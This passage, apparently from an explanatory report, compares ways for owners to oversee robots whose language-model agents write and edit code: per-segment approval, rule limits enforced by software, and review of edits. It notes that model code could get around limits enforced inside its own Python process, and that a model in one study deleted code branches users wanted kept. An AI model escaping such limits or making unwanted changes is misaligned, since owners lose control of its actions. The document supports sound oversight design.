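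The paper reports that edits can pass this test and still do harm. Its example is a set of kitchen tasks the system had never practised. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent, success on these tasks was 23.75% after the first round of training, 17.5% after the second and 21.25% after the third. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the drop after the second round was from 19 successes to 14. That could easily be chance, and the paper doesn't trace it to a particular edit. With GPT-6 Astra, success on the same tasks rose from 30% to 43.75%.

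Other reasons to expect such damage are stronger than this example. The test covers only selected cases from the latest batch of runs, so it can miss a program that nobody ran recently. It also repeats each case only a few times, and an edit that makes a reliable program fail one run in five would still pass three test runs 51% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that the model can't read all 150 runs in full, so it reads summaries first and may misidentify the cause of a failure.

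An approval should therefore lapse when anything the program depends on changes, including the skills it calls and the detectors that evaluate its predicates. Software could enforce this by storing a fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents) for each of these parts. If a fingerprint no longer matched, the robot would ask for a new approval before running the program.

### Three ways to review changing code

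The owner could approve each segment before it runs, approve limits on how the code may change, or review only the changes. None of these studies had people approve the plans or code, so the figures below for how much work approval would take are estimates based on how often the systems wrote something new.

| Method | What the owner reads | How often | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each segment | Every new program or written step | About 11 times per task in *EmbodyAgent* | Segments that look fine separately but are wrong together |
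| Approve limits | A list of rules | Once, and again when the rules change | Anything the rules don't mention |
| Review changes | Each edit, with a list of the programs it affects | Up to 20 times for one task in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* | Small edits with effects the owner can't foresee |

An owner who approves each segment sees the real scene, including any red candle on the table, and doesn't have to imagine it. But the reviews would slow the task down. A successful run in *EmbodyAgent* took a median of 136 seconds, and spending 30 seconds on each of 11 programs would add five and a half minutes. If the owner wrongly rejected 5% of good segments, 43% of 11-segment tasks and 84% of 36-segment tasks would have at least one needless stop. The table may also change while the owner is reading, and the robot would then run approved code in a scene the owner never saw.

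The best evidence on this method comes from the trip-planning task in He and colleagues' study, where approving each action helped but did not stop most of the mistakes.

Limits take the owner the least time. Kumar's cap on movements applied to all 20 versions of the stacking program without anyone having to read them. A rule such as "touch only mugs" would protect the candle whatever the code did, although it would depend on the mug detector. The model's code must not be able to alter the software that enforces the limits. Dai and colleagues warn that the Python process that runs their model's code does not provide secure isolation, so the code might get around limits enforced inside that process. As with model checking, somebody has to think of each rule in advance.

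Reviewing changes works best when the code changes slowly. Wang and colleagues' system, using GPT-6 Astra, kept only 12 edits over 2,700 training runs, few enough for one person to read carefully. Knowing what an edit will do is harder. Software could help by finding every approved program that uses the edited skill, running each one in stored scenes before and after the edit, and showing the owner any run that came out differently. For the wider definition of red, the owner would see a picture of oranges in the fruit bowl, if one of the stored scenes included oranges. In the soccer study, a list of changes would have shown users that the model had deleted branches they wanted to keep.

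This method is of little use within a task, because each program in *EmbodyAgent* is new and has no earlier version to compare with. The programs also consist mostly of numbers. Approving segments would be more practical with a library like Wang and colleagues', where the agent writes short programs using skills such as `pick`. The owner could review the skills once, use software to detect later edits to them, and then read a few lines before each segment. If the robot's code consists only of raw movements, the owner is unlikely to spot a mistake by reading it and will have to rely on limits and on simulated pictures of what the robot is about to do.
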